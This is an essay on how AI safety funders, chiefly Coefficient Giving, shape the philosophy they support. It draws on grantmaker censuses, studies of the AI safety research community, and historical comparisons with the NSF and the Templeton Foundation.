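Coefficient Giving converts other goods into health and income. When it funds work on housing supply or scientific progress, it estimates the resulting gains in each. A reform that lets a city build more homes therefore scores well if people find better-paid jobs, and its effect on an old neighbourhood counts only as far as it changes somebody's health or earnings. Coefficient Giving warns that models overvalue what is easily measured, but it has a good defence of using them. Defining acceptable trade-offs, it says, "forces us to confront these questions head-on". A funder that refuses to put a value on a year of healthy life still has to choose between tuberculosis drugs and economic reform, and nobody can see what value its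 choice implied.

How much this matters to philosophers depends on what they argue. If a philosopher argues that a healthy year is worth twice what the funder assumes, the funder can update that figure in its model, and the ranking of grants can change the same day. To accept the argument that small gains to many people never make up for a serious loss to one person, the funder would need a separate rule. Crary's objection is harder still to accommodate, because she rejects the goal of doing the most good per dollar, and any estimate of what her essay is worth would assume that goal.

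Coefficient Giving divides its budget among worldviews, so a single calculation does not have to decide where all the money goes. Within each cause, however, its staff still look for the highest expected impact per dollar. The worldviews seem to differ about what is good and how to find it, but no share of the budget is obviously meant for people who reject the aim of maximising the good.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a slower effect he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. A person who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring more about steps than health. Similarly, a philosopher who began by wondering how people should live with powerful machines might end up writing only papers that could change an estimate. The philosopher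 would not feel censored, because they would now want to write those papers. Showing that this has happened would require following philosophers for several years, before and after they accepted funding.

Some grantmakers worry about a similar effect on the people they fund. One defended loose criteria for AI advocacy grants, arguing that groups scored by their meetings with congressional staff would schedule useless meetings. Because these funders seldom calculate the value of an AI grant, measuring grants on a common scale probably has more influence on how much money AI gets than on which philosopher receives it.

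### Who makes the grants

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the staff who made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. One person had spent ten years in a senior post at a mainstream non-profit, probably raising money, and three others had led teams or done front-line work at ordinary charities. He also counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on these teams, and estimated that AI governance in the United States had three researchers for every advocate.

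He had a stake in the result, because several of these funders had turned down his group. He says he sent all five a draft and that their corrections did not affect his main point. The similar ratios suggest that researchers like to fund researchers, but they could also mean that both grantmakers and grantees think the field needs research first, which may be true. His census is good evidence that the grantmakers trained in similar jobs, but weak evidence that they share philosophical views, because he recorded where they had worked and not what they had studied.

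Shared training does more damage where results cannot correct the mistakes it passes on. A funder of malaria programmes can learn from malaria rates which of its grantmakers judged well. Nobody can check whether a paper on AI governance lowered the risk of catastrophe, so a grantmaker can hold a mistaken idea of good work for a whole career. Recruits from older foundations would bring uncorrected habits too, but their mistakes would be different, and agreement between people whose errors are independent counts for more under shrinkage.

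Before compiling the census, its author had run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A provider could earn up to 8 points for supplying as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored criteria that could not be counted, and the scores were public. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund also scored applications, from −5 to +5, and approved those whose average passed a threshold, which was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later 2.9. Both methods combine different merits into one number, but applicants for homelessness grants could see how each criterion was weighted and dispute the weights. A philosopher whose application to the Fund averaged 2.4 could not find out whether the managers disliked the argument, the topic or the prose.

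Assessing an acquaintance also takes less time than assessing a stranger. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his own team, says that a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet", whereas someone he already knows is much easier to assess. Suppose a grantmaker has 100 hours and needs 2 hours to assess an acquaintance and 20 to assess a stranger, so they can consider 50 acquaintances or 5 strangers. If one acquaintance in ten deserves a grant, the acquaintances yield five good grants, and the strangers could match that only if all five deserved one. A grantmaker who cares only about expected value therefore has a reason to stay within their network, which usually excludes critical theorists, even though the time saved has no bearing on the quality of the philosophy.

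Funders have many acquaintances in the field to choose from. Transformer reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours, and that a small circle of like-minded donors funds the main programmes that train alignment researchers. It adds that many of these people also live together, date and socialise, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Academics often marry each other too, and a small field that worked almost alone for a decade was bound to be close-knit.

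### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (April 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is the most direct study of how this community forms its beliefs. It treats the community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of them, and keeps reading safety papers there. Each step leads naturally to the next, and the student may never meet an informed person who doubts the starting point.

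The Future Fund's 2022 contest combined forecasts, essays and prizes. An entrant already familiar with these methods would have had a large advantage over an equally good philosopher who was not.

Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community in detail, and they deliberately said little about others, such as AI ethics researchers. Their study therefore cannot show that AI safety is more closed than neighbouring fields. Economists also have their own seminars, working papers and prizes. Describing how people came to believe something also does not settle whether it is true.

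Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, provide part of the missing comparison. They sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by whether the keywords came from AI safety or AI ethics, then traced co-authorship. About 83% of collaborations were within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so the critics of AI safety collaborate within their own field nearly as much as safety researchers do. These figures may exaggerate the divide, since about half of the 4,564 authors in the network had published work that used terms from both fields. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where many safety researchers publish first.

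The habits may begin before any funder is involved. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of real people are valuable, but those with technical backgrounds valued them less and worked less with other disciplines. One interviewee complained that "People have this obsession with a single metric." The interviewees had volunteered and probably valued studies of people more than most researchers do, and only ten of the survey's respondents worked mainly on normative questions. Still, if a university department has taught someone which evidence counts, a grantmaker who hires or funds that person inherits the preference.

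Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found a pattern in research papers that resembles the record of funded dissent. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the result. The sample is very small, and only one person coded it. Still, a community can be frank about its doubts and rely almost entirely on its own members to test them.

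### Paying for one's own defence

A donor who maximises expected value might pay a philosopher who defends the practice and then cite the philosopher as a reason for continuing. The payment makes the philosopher's agreement weaker evidence for the practice, though it does not make the argument itself worse.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that maximising expected value is the right rule. It pays a philosopher who already likes the rule and would defend it 90% of the time if it were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong. A defence then raises the funder's confidence to only 53%, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8). If the philosopher had started out neutral, and would defend a right rule 90% of the time but a wrong one only 30% of the time, the same paper would raise it to 75%. Criticism from the sympathetic philosopher would lower it from 50% to 33%, because that philosopher is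 twice as likely to criticise the rule if it is wrong. A funder that can follow the argument also learns from the argument itself, whoever wrote it. When a funder has to take a conclusion on trust, it learns most from grantees who disagree with the rule when they were expected to support it.

The funders have paid for a good deal of disagreement, both at the Global Priorities Institute and through the 2023 contest. Longview's help with the reply to Pettigrew looks more like paying for a defence, but the record as a whole doesn't fit the simple view that money buys agreement.

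Most of these critics argue with probabilities and decision rules, and the circle could survive in that form. Transformer's article is an exception here as well. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's main funder and warns, without any calculation, of an "intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It quotes the director of the Center for AI Safety, who blames a misguided enthusiasm for one line of technical research partly on "associated grantmakers". However, this is journalism, and the funder chose to support the outlet, not this article. The writer also accepts that AI may be extremely dangerous and argues that the field therefore needs outside scrutiny. An essay like O'Sullivan's, which treats the talk of extinction as the problem, would be a better test of how much criticism the funder tolerates.

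Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees share the movement's outlook and may give through the same advisers. One member of the movement compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if every researcher is honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug does not work. If the comparison holds, groups calling for binding limits on AI companies will see their funding grow more slowly than the rest of the field's. Philosophers who argue that nobody should build these systems could face the same difficulty, while work on an AI system's character would not threaten the value of anyone's shares. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, has still said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

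### A government panel and the philosophy of science

If expected-value methods were the reason funders got philosophy that resembled their own thinking, funders with other methods should not have this problem. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, set up a sub-programme for the history and philosophy of science in 1958 and relied on philosophers to advise it on proposals. Critics of the AI funders often recommend this kind of peer review.

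During the 1950s, American philosophers of science began to avoid questions about the role of moral and political values in science, and these questions eventually dropped out of the mainstream. Vaesen and Katzav (2019), in *The National Science Foundation and philosophy of science's withdrawal from social concerns*, attribute this at least partly to the foundation's History and Philosophy of Science sub-programme. They argue that its advisers promoted "value-free" work, which studies the logic of science apart from its social role, at the expense of other approaches.

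In *The Institutional Stabilization of Philosophy of Science*, Dewulf finds no evidence that anyone marked down work on science and society. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom historians often blame for narrowing the field, advised the foundation in 1952 that it included "Relations between science and society." Ernest Nagel, one of the first five advisers, put the social conditions of science on his own syllabus. Three of the other advisers never published on the subject, but that doesn't show they thought little of it.

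Dewulf also found a rare record of refusals, Nagel's worksheet for a meeting in March 1959. It lists four proposals in philosophy of science:

| Applicant | Subject | Could count as value-laden? | Nagel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Feigl | Concepts of physical science | No | Reject |
| Abraham Edel | Variables in social science | Yes | Accept |
| Richard Montague | Metamathematics | No | Accept |
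| Robert Mulligan | Evolution of man | Yes | Reject |

He rejected one proposal of each kind, including one from Feigl, a leading logical empiricist and the sort of philosopher the advisers supposedly favoured. Four proposals and one adviser are too few to settle the matter, and hardly any other records survive, because the foundation did not publish its panel's discussions and most advisers threw their reports away.

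Vaesen and Katzav also list philosophers with social interests whom the foundation never supported. Dewulf examines 14 of them and concludes that only four were recognisable as philosophers of science. Of the four, Sidney Hook had turned to politics and Philip Wiener to the history of ideas. Defenders of the funding explanation reply that philosophy of science was already established early in the century and that work on values was central to it. The two sides therefore disagree about who belonged to the field, which was part of what the advisers were deciding. A list of critical theorists whom AI funders have never supported would raise the same difficulty, since a funder could answer that most of them do not work on AI risk.

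On Dewulf's own account, philosophy of science became a recognised branch of academic philosophy around 1959, with standard courses and a journal that no longer welcomed loosely written reflections by scientists and amateurs. No prominent professional was then producing work on science and society that teachers could assign and students could imitate, so the next generation wrote about something else. This explanation does not depend on advisers being hostile to such work. The same thing could easily be happening with AI. The Future Fund could point to Carlsmith's report as an example of what it liked, but a historian who wants to write about AI risk for a funder has no equally famous example to follow, and neither does the grantmaker judging the proposal. If this is the main obstacle, one admired historical study could do more for other traditions than a change in funders' criteria.

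The comparison assumes that money steers scholars, and the evidence for that in AI safety is mixed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that funding and research "almost never arrive together". By its count, research on the inner workings of AI models attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while money for AI governance ran ahead of publications. The $1 million looks low for such a popular subject and may depend on how funders label their grants. Government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to the analysis. If the new public institutes mainly want to test AI models, philosophers would gain little from this shift, so private funders' preferences may still matter more to them than to engineers.

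### Religion and the humanities

The investor John Templeton set up the John Templeton Foundation in 1987 to support research on what it calls the big questions, including questions about religion. Applicants submit a short inquiry, staff invite some of them to submit full proposals, and outside experts review those proposals. Templeton's interests determine which subjects qualify, and the philosophy the foundation has funded largely reflects them. It has supported analytic theology, which applies the methods of analytic philosophy to religious doctrine, and it gave millions of dollars each to philosophers' projects on free will and immortality.

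Researchers on these projects did not have to reach comforting conclusions. John Martin Fischer, who led the work on immortality at the University of California, Riverside, later co-wrote a book arguing that near-death experiences are not evidence of the supernatural. Templeton's founder chose the questions, and his foundation funded researchers who reached different answers. Open Philanthropy did much the same with its contest on AI.

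A field can also lean one way for reasons other than its donors. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about 73% accepted or leaned towards atheism, while about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God. Religious people are more likely to want to study religion, with or without a grant. People who already worry about AI are likewise more likely to write about its dangers, so funders and the philosophers they support would still share some views if the funders chose applicants by lottery.

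Humanity AI may become the closest comparison to Coefficient Giving, because it also funds work on AI and has about as much money. Ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, announced it in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving spent more than $205 million on its programme for advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, a similar rate. The ten foundations coordinate their own grants and contribute to a common fund, with priorities that include democracy, education, work and culture. They chose these as matters of public concern and did not rank them by expected good per dollar.

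A year is too short for Humanity AI to have produced a body of philosophy. It will probably support scholars of power, labour and culture, and a decision theorist will probably find it as narrow as Crary finds Coefficient Giving. It would be more surprising, and more informative, if either funder went against its habits, for example if Humanity AI paid somebody to estimate the probability that AI will entrench a tyranny, or if Coefficient Giving paid for a critical history of the idea of superintelligence.

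### When a good fit is to be expected

A panel of philosophers, a religious investor's foundation and a group of expected-value maximisers have each funded philosophy that suited them, or at least been accused of doing so. If nearly every funder does this, a match between one funder's outlook and the philosophy it funds is little evidence that the philosophy improves decisions.

The same observation does not support the charge that the preference is mere habit either, because a funder with a sound method also needs tools and will pay the people who make them. Astrologers and navigators both paid for tables of planetary positions. The tables suited both methods equally well, although astrology is false and the navigators' method worked, so the fit between tool and method could not show which method was sound. The tables were also accurate regardless of who bought them, so even a funder with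 a poor method can support good philosophy.

Defenders of the usefulness explanation can accept almost everything in this comparison. They can say that funders who multiply probabilities hire people who are good at probabilities, just as a hospital that relies on clinical trials hires statisticians. But the hospital's statisticians regularly find that a treatment the doctors believed in does not work, and whether patients recover does not depend on what the doctors were taught. Coefficient Giving has a check of this kind on its tuberculosis trials but not on the probability of an AI catastrophe, where philosophers have contributed most.
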